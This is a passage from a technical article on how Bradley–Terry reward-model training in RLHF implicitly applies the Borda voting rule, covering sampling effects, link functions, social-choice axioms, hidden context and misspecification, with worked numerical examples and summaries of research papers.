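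Training discards more information as the number of responses grows. With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise shares, but Fang and colleagues point out that there are only n − 1 free differences between rewards. Ten responses, for example, have 45 shares and nine free differences.

The error in the X–Y comparison carries over to the language model. Suppose the three responses start out equally likely and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has strength 1. Training against these rewards would ideally yield a model that produces X 51% of the time, Y 38% and Z 11%. Halpern and colleagues note that the response with the highest Borda score grows in probability by the largest factor, whatever the starting probabilities. According to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, the language model would always produce the Borda winner if there were no penalty.

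### From tournaments to annotators

Halpern and colleagues find the equality of fitted and observed wins in Zermelo's 1929 paper on rating tournament players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford in 1957. Henry Daniels restated it in 1969 for round-robin tournaments, in which everyone plays everyone, and Thomas Jech did the same in 1983 for incomplete ones. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) adds that Daniels connected the model to what we would now call a form of PageRank, the method for ranking web pages by their links.

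All five works assumed the results came from a Bradley–Terry model. Under that assumption, the equality was a fact about estimating real strengths, and nobody needed to ask what the estimates would mean if no such strengths existed. Halpern and colleagues credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the statement closest to the modern theorem, which allows any pairwise shares.

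Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the theorem to reward models. They study hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or whether the instructions asked for helpfulness or harmlessness. Averaging over the hidden context gives the shares p(a, b), and the theorem applies to these shares. They assume unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward function that can take any value for each response. They cite Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) for similar results without hidden context.

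They also tried it in a small simulation where the options were the numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. Average utility therefore rises steadily throughout. The Borda score rises to about 0.9 as the options approach 0.8, then drops to about 0.45, because half the time the options above 0.8 lose to everything below 0.8. The rewards from ordinary Bradley–Terry training closely followed the Borda scores, including the drop.

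### Rewards that depend on one another

In the proof, we changed the reward of one response and held the others fixed. A neural network can't generally do this, because all its rewards depend on the same parameters. Suppose a reward model could only multiply a response's length by some constant, and X was longer than Y but shorter than Z. Then X could never rank first, whatever its Borda score. Training would set only the slope with respect to that constant to zero, so fitted and observed wins would balance only in an average weighted by length.

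A large network is far more flexible than this. It also has far less data per response than the theorem assumes, because annotators never see most of the possible pairs. For responses that annotators haven't compared, the reward comes from what the network learned on others. Halpern and colleagues describe cases where a restricted reward function reverses a unanimous preference, which Borda never does.

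When the comparisons are balanced, Bradley–Terry training gives the Borda ranking of the sample, even a small one. The algebra holds for observed counts as well as population shares, which is why it applied to only five annotators. The sample's ranking may still differ from the population's.

### Unequal numbers of comparisons

Let n(a, b) be the number of times that annotators compared a with b. The condition for the minimum becomes

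Σ n(a, b) [σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b)] = 0

so each response's fitted number of wins equals its observed number. One standard algorithm works directly towards this equality. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which applies the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons of research proposals, uses strengths s(a) = exp(r(a)). The algorithm repeatedly replaces s(a) with a's number of wins divided by the sum of n(a, b)/(s(a) + s(b)). When the strengths stop changing, fitted and observed wins agree.

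The Borda theorem still holds if both responses in each comparison come from the same distribution. If D(a) is the probability of drawing a, the pair a, b appears in proportion to D(a)D(b). The factor D(a) cancels from the condition, so each opponent b has weight D(b) regardless of which response it is compared with. The rewards then give the same ranking as a Borda score that gives more weight to opponents drawn more often.

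These weights can change the winner. X is ahead of Y in the five-annotator profile because of its 5–0 win over Z. But if the language model writing the responses produces Z only 10% of the time, and X and Y 45% each, Y gets the higher reward. The weighted Borda scores, with self-comparisons counted as ties, are then 50.5% for X and 55.5% for Y. The two are level when Z makes up exactly a fifth of the responses, so that annotators compare X with Y twice as often as they compare either with Z. A developer who changes the sampling settings can therefore change the winner unintentionally, even if every annotator's preferences stay the same.

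If different responses face different opponents, rewards need not follow win rates at all. Suppose annotators make ten comparisons of each of three pairs:

- A beats D six times.
- C beats B six times.
- C beats D nine times.

A has won 60% of its comparisons and B only 40%. But B's only opponent was C, which is much stronger than A's only opponent, D. The fitted odds are 9 to 1 for C over D and 1.5 to 1 for both C over B and A over D. These imply odds of 4 to 1 for B over A, although nobody compared the two. This correction is sensible if the Bradley–Terry model is true, but if it isn't, annotators might well prefer A.

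*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* recommends summarizing sports leagues with uneven schedules by round-robin winning percentage, which is a team's average fitted probability of beating each other team. This is a fitted Borda score. It would be 69% for B and 31% for A. But most of the probabilities in these averages come from the model, so the percentage can't be used as an independent check on the model.

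### When the best rewards are infinite

If all annotators prefer the same one of two responses, a larger reward gap between the two always makes their labels more probable, so no finite gap is best. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) prove that the best gap for a single pair is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of annotators who prefer the first response. This gap grows without limit as p approaches one.

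With more responses, a unanimous comparison doesn't always cause this problem. If we draw an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once, the best rewards are finite when the arrows lead from any response to any other, a condition known as strong connection. In the five-annotator profile, Z never beat X, but Z beat Y twice and Y beat X three times, so there is a path from Z to X and all the rewards are finite. If the two annotators who preferred Z to Y had preferred Y instead, no arrow would leave Z, and its reward would fall for as long as training continued. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) is about this situation.

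Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(a)², to the loss. This adds a term, λr(a), to the condition for the minimum. The term also rises with the reward, so the Borda order still holds, and the penalty keeps the rewards finite. The penalty has to apply to the rewards themselves, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover ordinary weight decay, which penalises the network's parameters.

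### What is special about the logistic function

Bradley and Terry's formula is only one way to turn a reward gap into a probability. Any increasing function F that rises from 0 to 1 with F(t) = 1 − F(−t) could replace σ. Statisticians call F the link. In Thurstone's 1927 model, annotators perceive the quality of each response with a normally distributed error, which makes F the cumulative normal distribution.

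For a general link, the pair a, b contributes

[F′ / (F(1 − F))] × (F − p)

to the slope of the loss, where F and its derivative F′ are taken at the gap r(a) − r(b). The second factor is the difference between fitted and observed, as before. The first is a weight. For the logistic function, F′ equals F(1 − F), so the weight is always one and the differences simply add up. A constant weight requires F′ = cF(1 − F) for some constant c, and the only links that satisfy this are logistic functions, with c as their scale.

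For Thurstone's link, the weight is about 1.6 when the gap is zero, 1.8 when it is 1 and 2.4 when it is 2, so misfits count for more in lopsided contests. Suppose 100 annotators compare three responses, and 55 prefer Y to X, 99 prefer X to Z and 90 prefer Y to Z. Y wins 145 judgments and X wins 144, so Borda and the Bradley–Terry fit both put Y first. Thurstone's fit puts X first because it gives more weight to X's nine extra wins against Z. The leads are tiny in both fits, which choose different winners only in close contests like this one.

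*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) points out that, for any strictly increasing link, the rewards come in the same order as the sums of the fitted probabilities (the fitted Borda scores). This is easy to confuse with the Borda theorem, which concerns the observed Borda scores. Thurstone's rewards follow the fitted scores, but unlike in Bradley–Terry, those are not equal to the observed ones. The isotonic model allows a link with flat stretches, where responses with different rewards can be tied, so it ranks by the fitted Borda scores instead of the rewards.

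If Thurstone's model is true and data are plentiful, the choice of link doesn't affect the ranking. A better response is then more likely than a worse one to beat any given opponent, so it also has a higher Borda score, and Bradley–Terry training finds the right order despite using the wrong link. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this more generally, for errors that are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The link affects the ranking only when the data fit neither model or are too few.

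### Taking the majority's label first

Many projects keep only the majority's label for each comparison, which looks like data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues explain that this step changes the voting rule to Copeland's. Every p(a, b) above one half becomes 1, and every one below becomes 0. A response's Borda score on the new labels is then the share of opponents it beats by majority. For the five annotators, Y therefore replaces X at the top.

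It also affects the size of the rewards. Y now wins every comparison, so there is no finite solution without a penalty. With Siththaranjan and colleagues' penalty and X's reward at zero, Y gets about 1.76 if λ is 0.1 and 3.39 if λ is 0.01, and Z gets the negatives of these values. The gaps now depend on the penalty and not on how large the majorities were.

With small panels of annotators, the rule lies between the two. Suppose a large population holds the five annotators' rankings in the same proportions, and the developer draws a new panel at random for each comparison. The 60% who prefer Y to X form the majority in 65% of three-person panels and 68% of five-person panels. The same figures apply to Y against Z, while X always beats Z. X therefore stays first with panels of three, with 1.35 expected wins to Y's 1.30, but Y leads with panels of five, by 1.37 to 1.32. In this example, moving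 from three labels per comparison to five changes which response wins, though a developer would probably choose between them based on cost.

This is possible for Copeland because, like Borda and Kemeny, it depends only on pairwise shares. Many other rules don't. If one annotator ranks Y, X, Z and another ranks Z, X, Y, all three pairs are tied, as they are if the rankings are X, Y, Z and Z, Y, X. But X has no first places in the first case and one in the second, so no loss that uses only pairwise shares can implement plurality. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda is the only scoring rule that such a loss can implement. An and colleagues have designed separate losses to approximate Copeland and Kemeny.

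### Two assumptions about annotators' errors

Kemeny and Borda can produce different rankings from the same comparisons because they rest on different assumptions about error. Condorcet's model, which leads to Kemeny, assumes that annotators err at the same rate on every pair. In the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate is close to 50% for nearly equal responses and falls towards zero as the gap in quality grows.

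This changes what a large majority means. Under Kemeny's rule, X's 5–0 win over Z counts as five judgments in favour of every ranking that puts X above Z, and it has no bearing on whether X is better than Y. Under Bradley–Terry, a unanimous result suggests a large gap, so the 5–0 win is evidence that X is far above Z. Since Y beat Z only 3–2, it is also evidence that X is above Y, and in the fit this outweighs Y's direct win over X.

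Truchon's model, which also gives the Borda ranking, is the special case of the Bradley–Terry model in which the gap in quality between neighbouring responses is always the same. Bradley–Terry training estimates these gaps from the data and still produces the Borda ranking.

Errors made because the annotator can't quite tell which essay is better should become rarer as the gap grows. Accidental clicks and misread instructions may not, since they have little to do with the essays. When both models are fitted as well as possible, the five annotators' fifteen judgments are about 1.4 times as probable under the Bradley–Terry model as under Condorcet's. An advantage this small is weak evidence, because the Bradley–Terry model has two reward gaps to adjust, while Condorcet's has a ranking and one error rate. Fifteen judgments are also too few to show whether X or Y is the better estimate.

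## What the Borda rule's axioms predict for a learned reward

A developer can predict much about the learned rewards without knowing whether annotators err as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. An axiom is a property of the map from votes to rankings, so whether it holds doesn't depend on how the votes were produced. The training loss fixes this map, because it determines the best rewards for every possible dataset. The proof that these rewards follow the Borda ranking holds for any pairwise shares, so the rewards keep the Borda rule's properties even if the noise model is false. The same response would still rank first, but the model would no longer give a reason to believe it is probably the best.

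Similarly, the mean of a list of measurements is the maximum likelihood estimate of the true value if the errors follow a normal distribution. If they don't, that justification fails, but one huge measurement will still pull the mean up.

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, discuss a study in which Freedman and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two patients should receive a kidney. Freedman and colleagues fitted one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's answers and used the resulting ranking to help an algorithm prioritise patients. The noise model describes one person with an imprecise sense of each option's value, so pooling many people's answers partly undermines it. Noothigattu and colleagues think this makes checking the axioms especially important. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social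 Choice*, similarly treat axioms as a vocabulary for auditing learned systems, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) restates several of them for learning from human feedback.

### Three rules and seven axioms

The table compares the rule inside Bradley–Terry training with Kemeny and Copeland, which both chose Y for the five annotators:

| Axiom | Borda | Kemeny | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
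| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Yes | For the winner | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |
| Condorcet consistency | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement | Yes | For whole rankings only | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | No | No | No |
| Independence of clones | No | No | No |

The rules differ more than the last two rows suggest. If the majorities form a ranking, Kemeny and Copeland both return it, so adding a response can't change their order of the others unless it creates a tie or a cycle. Borda's order of the others can change even without a tie or a cycle.

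### Broadly acceptable responses and majority favourites

Because Borda violates the majority axiom, a reward model can score a response that nearly everyone finds acceptable above one that most annotators rank first. We can calculate how large that majority can be.

Suppose a share q of annotators rank Y first among m responses and a rival second, while the rest rank the rival first and Y last. Y's average probability of winning is then q. The rival loses only to Y, and only among the annotators who rank Y first, so its average is 1 − q/(m − 1). The rival therefore gets the higher reward whenever q is below (m − 1)/m.

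With three responses the threshold is two thirds, which is why Y lost among the five annotators despite getting 60% of the first places. The threshold is 90% with ten responses and 99% with a hundred. It assumes the worst case for Y, so a response that more than (m − 1)/m of annotators rank first always gets the highest reward. But this guarantee is weak when a developer samples many responses to each prompt.

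Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and note that the rule ranks polarising responses lower. A developer might want this in a general-purpose assistant. The classic criticism of the rule is that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

A Condorcet winner can rank lower than second. Suppose 51% of annotators rank four responses W, A, B, L and 49% rank them B, A, L, W. W beats each of the others by 51 to 49, but its average win rate of 51% is below A's 66.7% and B's 66%, so it comes third.

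A Condorcet winner can't have the lowest reward, however. If it did, its fitted probability of beating any given opponent would be at most one half, so its fitted wins would come to at most half of its comparisons. But it actually won more than half, and at the minimum of the loss every response's fitted wins equal its observed wins. By the same argument, a response that loses to every other by majority can't have the highest reward.

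The proof doesn't require equal numbers of comparisons, only that the response won a majority of its comparisons with each opponent it met. If a reward model does put such a response last, the developer should look for a reward function that is too restricted or training that stopped too early, because the Borda rule isn't the cause.

### Unanimous preferences and dishonest labels

If all annotators prefer A to B, everyone who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to that response. So if annotators compare every pair equally often, A wins more comparisons than B and gets the higher reward.

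This can fail when pairs are sampled unevenly. Suppose 50% of annotators rank four responses C, A, B, D, 40% rank them A, B, D, C, and 10% rank them A, D, B, C. Everyone prefers A to B. If the developer collects only comparisons of A with C, C with D, and B with D, the first two split evenly and B wins the third 90% of the time. Training then gives A, C and D the same reward and B a reward about 2.2 higher, and collecting more labels on those three pairs wouldn't correct this.

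Noothigattu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that holds even under uneven sampling. If A beat B more often than B beat A, and A has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other response, then A's reward is at least as high as B's. The guarantee doesn't apply in the example because A and B have no opponents in common.

Their main result is that an extra label for A over B can't lower A's reward relative to any other response, nor can it raise B's. This property, called monotonicity, holds for uneven data and for Thurstone's model as well as Bradley–Terry, although they found the general proof surprisingly difficult.

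Unfortunately, it also makes some dishonest answers effective. An annotator who wants Y to win can falsely report that Z is better than X, which lowers X relative to everything, including Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that reward learning inherits this incentive from Borda. Three of the five annotators honestly rank Y, X, Z. If two of them report Y, Z, X instead, X's Borda score falls from 7 to 5 while Y's stays at 6, so Y wins. Paid annotators may not care enough to do this, but an organised group of users might.

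### Extra responses and paraphrases

Z affects the order of X and Y even though it has no chance of winning. With Z in the data, X gets a higher reward than Y. Without Z, Y beats X three votes to two and gets the higher reward. The gap between two rewards therefore depends partly on which other responses the language model produced.

Paraphrases can have the same effect. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of Y that every annotator ranks just below the original. The Borda scores become 11 for Y, 9 for X, 6 for the paraphrase and 4 for Z, so one paraphrase is enough to put Y first. If annotators can't tell the versions of Y apart and choose between them at random, it takes three paraphrases, which give each version 13.5 points to X's 13. Paraphrases help Y because each one adds another opponent that beats X 3–2.

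A developer can test for this by adding paraphrases to the training comparisons for some prompts and checking whether the rewards of the original responses change order. Halpern and colleagues point out that exact duplicates are usually easy to remove, but near-duplicates are harder to find and become a larger source of variation as models write more fluent paraphrases.

### Pooling two batches of comparisons

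Like any maximum likelihood estimate, Bradley–Terry rewards satisfy reinforcement. If two batches of comparisons give exactly the same rewards, the pooled data give those rewards too, however the developer sampled the pairs.

However, two batches will almost never give exactly the same rewards. They are more likely to agree on the ranking. If each batch compares every pair equally often, that is enough, because a response with more wins in both batches has more wins overall. If the sampling is uneven, pooling can reverse a ranking on which both batches agree. In this example, annotators compare A and B only with C, and C's reward is set to zero:

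| Data | A beats C | B beats C | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 9 of 10 | 80 of 100 | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| Second batch | 70 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Pooled | 79 of 110 | 86 of 110 | 0.94 | 1.28 |

Both batches give the ranking A, B, C, but the pooled data give B, A, C, an example of Simpson's paradox. C does better in the second batch, where most of A's comparisons took place, so pooling makes A look weaker than it did in either batch.

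Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the same kind of reversal can happen with any random utility model, a class that includes Bradley–Terry and Thurstone. They don't consider their counterexamples pathological. A developer who buys labels from two suppliers, or adds responses from a newer language model to old data, could easily create such an imbalance. Fitting a reward model to each batch separately before pooling would reveal any reversal.

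### Hidden context and average utility

The axioms describe what happens to rankings, but a developer may care more about how much good a response does. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare the learned rewards with average utility when labels depend on hidden context, such as who the annotator was.

Their result about independent errors, from the last section, also applies here. The two rankings agree if each response's deviations from its average utility are independent of the others' and have the same well-behaved distribution. Opinions can vary widely, as long as they vary about as much for every response. A polarising response breaks this condition because people differ over it much more than over the others.

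One of their examples has three responses:

- A is worth 10 to 60% of annotators and nothing to the rest.
- B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest.
- C is worth 2 to everyone.

The average utilities are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. Majority votes give the same order, since A beats B and C by 60 to 40 and B beats C by 90 to 10. But 40% of annotators rank A last, so A wins only 60% of its comparisons on average, while B wins 65%. The Borda rule therefore ranks B above A, and Bradley–Terry training gives B the higher reward.

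The reverse problem arises when a minority cares much more than the majority. In another of their examples, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the service for most users, but students who need the grant may never hear of it.

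Both errors occur because training in effect replaces each annotator's utility for a response with the share of other responses that the annotator likes less. This follows from Siththaranjan and colleagues' result that a response's Borda score is its average percentile. A response that changes someone's life can have the same percentile as one that is slightly better than the rest. Using percentiles therefore discounts strong needs, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme demands, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

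No other way of processing the comparisons can fix this in general, because the labels don't record how much annotators care.

### An experiment with mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden context on language-model rewards. They used HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both kinds of label isn't given the standard behind each one, so the standard is hidden context.

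Their first attempt failed to hide the labelling standard because the models could infer it from the prompt. Most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, while most helpfulness prompts were ordinary requests. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the original standard, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time.

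They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a reward model on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, or both. To test each model, they collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a language model into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained one safe and one harmful response. They also measured how often each model's preferences matched human helpfulness labels on a separate test set.

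| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Harmful responses often do what the user asked, so they can win many of the helpfulness comparisons. The model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels preferred 47 of the 187 harmful responses, compared with seven for the model trained on harmlessness labels alone. Mixing the labels therefore made the rewards much less safe, but the harmlessness model was useless for judging helpfulness.

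This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence for the Borda rule in particular. The combined model's 25.1% is close to 28%, the midpoint of the other two, and many ways of mixing two standards would give a result in between. With only two responses to compare, Borda, Kemeny and Copeland all choose the majority's favourite. A stronger test would have many annotators rank at least three responses to each prompt and use only the prompts where the Borda and majority rankings differ. The experiment also measured only the rewards, without training a language model on them.

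Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models that give each response a distribution of possible rewards instead of one number. A wide distribution suggests that the labels conflict. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in reward when the model was trained on helpfulness labels, 77% when it was trained on harmlessness labels, and 53% when it was trained on both. The method detected the hidden context even though the training data didn't include which standard applied to which label.

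The distributions can also help a developer avoid contested responses. One such model ranked the harmful response higher in 32.1% of pairs when the researchers compared average rewards, and in 13.4% when they compared the 1st percentile of each distribution. Agreement with the helpfulness labels stayed at 66.2%. However, this method penalises all contested responses, including those on which a developer might want to side with the majority or with an expert minority.

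### One annotator for each comparison

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why reward learning works so well in practice if it violates the majority axioms. They answer that it satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency under mild conditions. The main assumption, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) state it in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, is that a single annotator labels each comparison.

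This follows from the Borda theorem. If each pair has one label, or a developer keeps only the majority's label, every observed share is 0 or 1, so the Borda and Copeland rankings coincide. If the labels also contain no cycle, the top response beat all the others, the next beat all but one, and so on, so both rankings agree with the majority.

However, the "majority" for each pair is the one person who labelled it. Suppose the developer draws one of the five annotators at random for each pair. X always beats Z, and 40% of the time it also beats Y and comes first. Y beats both X and Z 36% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the three labels form a cycle and all the rewards are equal. X therefore gets the highest reward more often than Y does, even though Y is the Condorcet winner among the five annotators.

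If the same pairs recur with a new annotator each time, the shares and the Borda ranking approach those of the whole population. A neural network can have a similar effect even if no pair repeats, because it learns from many similar pairs. One label per comparison therefore guarantees agreement with the labels in the dataset, which may be a poor guide to what most people prefer.

### Restricted reward functions

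The Borda theorem assumes that training can choose each response's reward freely. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that if the reward must be a linear function of a response's features, Bradley–Terry training can violate even Pareto optimality.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* finds the same failure with polynomials of any fixed degree and with some small neural networks. The reward is fitted to all comparisons at once, so differences that are common or large in the data can outweigh a small difference on which everyone agrees. For linear rewards, Pareto optimality holds if the feature differences between compared items are equal in length and spread evenly over all directions, but real datasets are unlikely to be so regular.

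If a network represents two responses identically, it must give them the same reward, even if every annotator prefers one of them. Dong and colleagues show that more detailed representations reduce this kind of error but can expose more majority cycles, which no set of rewards can fit. In their experiments, which included three real preference datasets, an intermediate level of detail often gave the lowest total error.

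A developer can measure how often a large reward model reverses unanimous preferences by holding out pairs on which several annotators all agreed and counting how many the model gets wrong. Some of those errors will come from having too little data, so the developer should also check whether they become rarer as the training set grows.

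## What a wrong noise model costs

A model is misspecified when the data don't come from it, as when annotators don't err in the way the Bradley–Terry formula describes. The effect depends on whether annotators share a true ranking. If they do, the developer may only need more labels, or may get the right order of rewards with the wrong gaps between them. If annotators want different things, the top-ranked response may serve them much worse on average than another would, however many people the developer asks.

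### The number of votes needed

Suppose annotators submit rankings from a Mallows model, in which each pair ordered opposite to the true ranking makes a vote less likely by the same factor φ. Kemeny is then the maximum likelihood estimator, but other rules can also find the true ranking. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2013) consider requiring the maximum likelihood rule too stringent, and ask how many votes a rule needs to find the true ranking. They study rules, such as Kemeny and Copeland, that return the ranking given by the pairwise majorities whenever those majorities form one. The number of votes that all these rules need grows only logarithmically with the number of responses, and no rule does better asymptotically.

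If φ is 2/3, each vote has a 60% chance of correctly ordering two neighbours in the true ranking, however many responses there are, and a higher chance for distant pairs. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far averages stray from their expected values, n votes give the wrong majority for any one pair with probability at most exp(−0.02n). Multiplying this by the number of pairs bounds the chance that any majority is wrong, so about 340 votes are enough to keep that chance below 5% for ten responses, and about 575 for a hundred. The same numbers apply to Copeland, even though it isn't the maximum likelihood estimator under any noise model.

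Plurality does much worse. Under the Mallows model, a response's chance of being ranked first is multiplied by φ with each place down the true ranking. With twenty responses and φ = 2/3, the second-worst is ranked first about once in 4,400 votes and the worst about once in 6,600. Plurality needs roughly 180,000 votes to put the bottom two in the right order 95% of the time, compared with 3,100 when there are ten responses. Putting the top two in the right order with the same reliability takes only about 120 votes.

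Asking annotators to approve several responses doesn't solve the problem if everyone approves the same number. *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* (Caragiannis and Micha, 2017) proves that the number of votes needed to recover the whole ranking still grows exponentially with the number of responses. If each annotator instead approves a random number of responses, the number of votes needed grows only polynomially. The cutoff between approved and rejected responses then varies between annotators, so it sometimes separates each pair of neighbours in the ranking.

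The Borda rule avoids plurality's problem because it uses every position. With φ = 2/3, a vote gives the better of two neighbours in the true order at least 0.2 more Borda points on average, however many responses there are. Bradley–Terry training on all the pairs in these rankings would therefore recover the true order given enough votes, even though its noise model is wrong.

### Separate comparisons

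In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) study when methods that use pairwise labels converge to the best ranking. They prove that Bradley–Terry estimation and a version of Borda both converge under a "low-noise" condition strictly more general than the Bradley–Terry model. A method based on support vector machines, a type of classifier, converges under a still weaker condition. Rajkumar and Agarwal found the result for Bradley–Terry more surprising than that for Borda, but the two methods give the same ranking when annotators compare all pairs equally often.

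Some condition of this kind is necessary. If annotators judge every pair correctly more than half the time, the majorities eventually match the true ranking, but Borda recovers it only if the winner of each majority contest also has the higher average win rate. In the five-annotator profile, Y beats X by majority but X has the higher win rate. Borda therefore ranks X above Y, and more labels in the same proportions would only increase confidence in that order.

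Given enough comparisons, counting wins ranks responses correctly if the better of two responses beats any other response at least as often as the worse one does, as is the case under Thurstone's model. The number of comparisons needed depends mainly on the gap between win rates. If two responses win 70% and 60% of their comparisons with randomly drawn opponents, about 120 comparisons for each will put them in the right order 95% of the time. If the gap is one percentage point, each response needs about 12,000.

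Reward models rarely have nearly this much data per response. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models from over 1.7 million comparisons. In typical reward-model data, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for every response requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

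A reward model avoids this by learning from features that responses share. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's rewards can approach the true ones, up to an added constant, with more comparisons. However, their proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that the true reward varies smoothly with the features, and that training comes close to the best possible fit. The proof therefore does not cover a misspecified model.

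### The right order with the wrong gaps

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only needs order consistency, meaning that it gives the truly better response the higher reward. In their view, it doesn't need to predict how often annotators prefer one response to another. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward is order consistent.

One general assumption is that annotators are right with a probability that rises from one half towards one as the gap in true reward grows. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are special cases. Under this assumption, the true order of any pair predicts the label better than the reverse order. A flexible model trained to predict as many labels correctly as possible will therefore learn the true order if it has enough data, whatever exact formula relates the reward gap to the probability.

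The formal guarantee for imperfect models is less useful. It requires the reward model to agree with more than 85% of the labels, but a model can't be expected to match more labels than annotators get right. In Sun and colleagues' example, annotators get 67.5% right in one setting and 84.3% in the most favourable one. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover either case, although the basic argument still holds.

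Order consistency is enough for best-of-n sampling, but not for training with a penalty for drift, which also uses the reward gaps.

Sun and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without showing it the opponent, and use the predicted log-odds as the reward. If all responses face the same mix of opponents, this reward follows the Borda ranking, as Bradley–Terry rewards do, but the gaps between rewards can differ. For the five annotators, the average win rates of 70%, 60% and 20% give rewards of 0.85 for X, 0.41 for Y and −1.39 for Z. If the responses start out equally likely and the penalty has strength 1, the language model would ideally produce X 57% of the time, Y 37% and Z 6%. With Bradley–Terry rewards, these figures are 51%, 38% and 11%.

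A wrong noise model can also make bad responses more common. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model on 90% of comparisons and click at random on the other 10%. One prompt has two responses with a true reward gap of 4, and another has two with a gap of 1. Fitted to many labels, the rewards have gaps of only 2.65 and 0.89:

| True gap | Worse response's share with true rewards | With learned rewards | With learned rewards and a weaker penalty |
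|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% | 20.8% |

The order is correct for both prompts, but the much worse response appears almost four times as often as it should. Reducing the penalty strength to 0.66 corrects this but makes the worse response to the other prompt too rare. No single penalty strength corrects both, because random clicks compress large reward gaps more than small ones.

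Large reward gaps are hard to estimate even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. When the observed share rises from 50% to 51%, the estimated gap grows by 0.04, but when it rises from 98% to 99%, the gap grows by 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses whose rewards are fairly close.

### Annotators with different utilities

If annotators want different things, there may be no true order for a reward model to recover. A developer could still try to find the response with the highest average utility. In one hidden-context example, Bradley–Terry training ranked a response with an average utility of 2.8 above one with an average of 6. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works out how large such losses can be.

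They measure the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method might deliver only half of what was possible. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and makes choices according to a personal Bradley–Terry model:

P(user prefers a to b) = σ(η(u(a) − u(b)))

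Here η measures how reliably users choose the response they prefer, and it is the same for every user. Gölz and colleagues study one prompt with an unlimited number of users. In their main model, the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from the same distribution.

This is different from fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everybody. Even if each user follows the formula exactly, the population's average choice probabilities generally don't.

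### Why comparisons can hide average utility

Suppose η is 4.6, so that a user chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons. About 19% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 81% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The first group chooses A almost every time, while the second chooses the other response only 61% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. Comparisons between two of the other responses also split evenly.

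A's average utility is 0.187, compared with 0.081 for each of the others, but every comparison is a 50–50 split. If each user provides one label, the data do not distinguish A from the others. With many responses to choose from, any method is therefore very unlikely to pick A and will usually deliver less than half the available utility. Halpern and colleagues note that average utility can be impossible to identify even with two responses, unless choice probabilities rise linearly with the utility gap.

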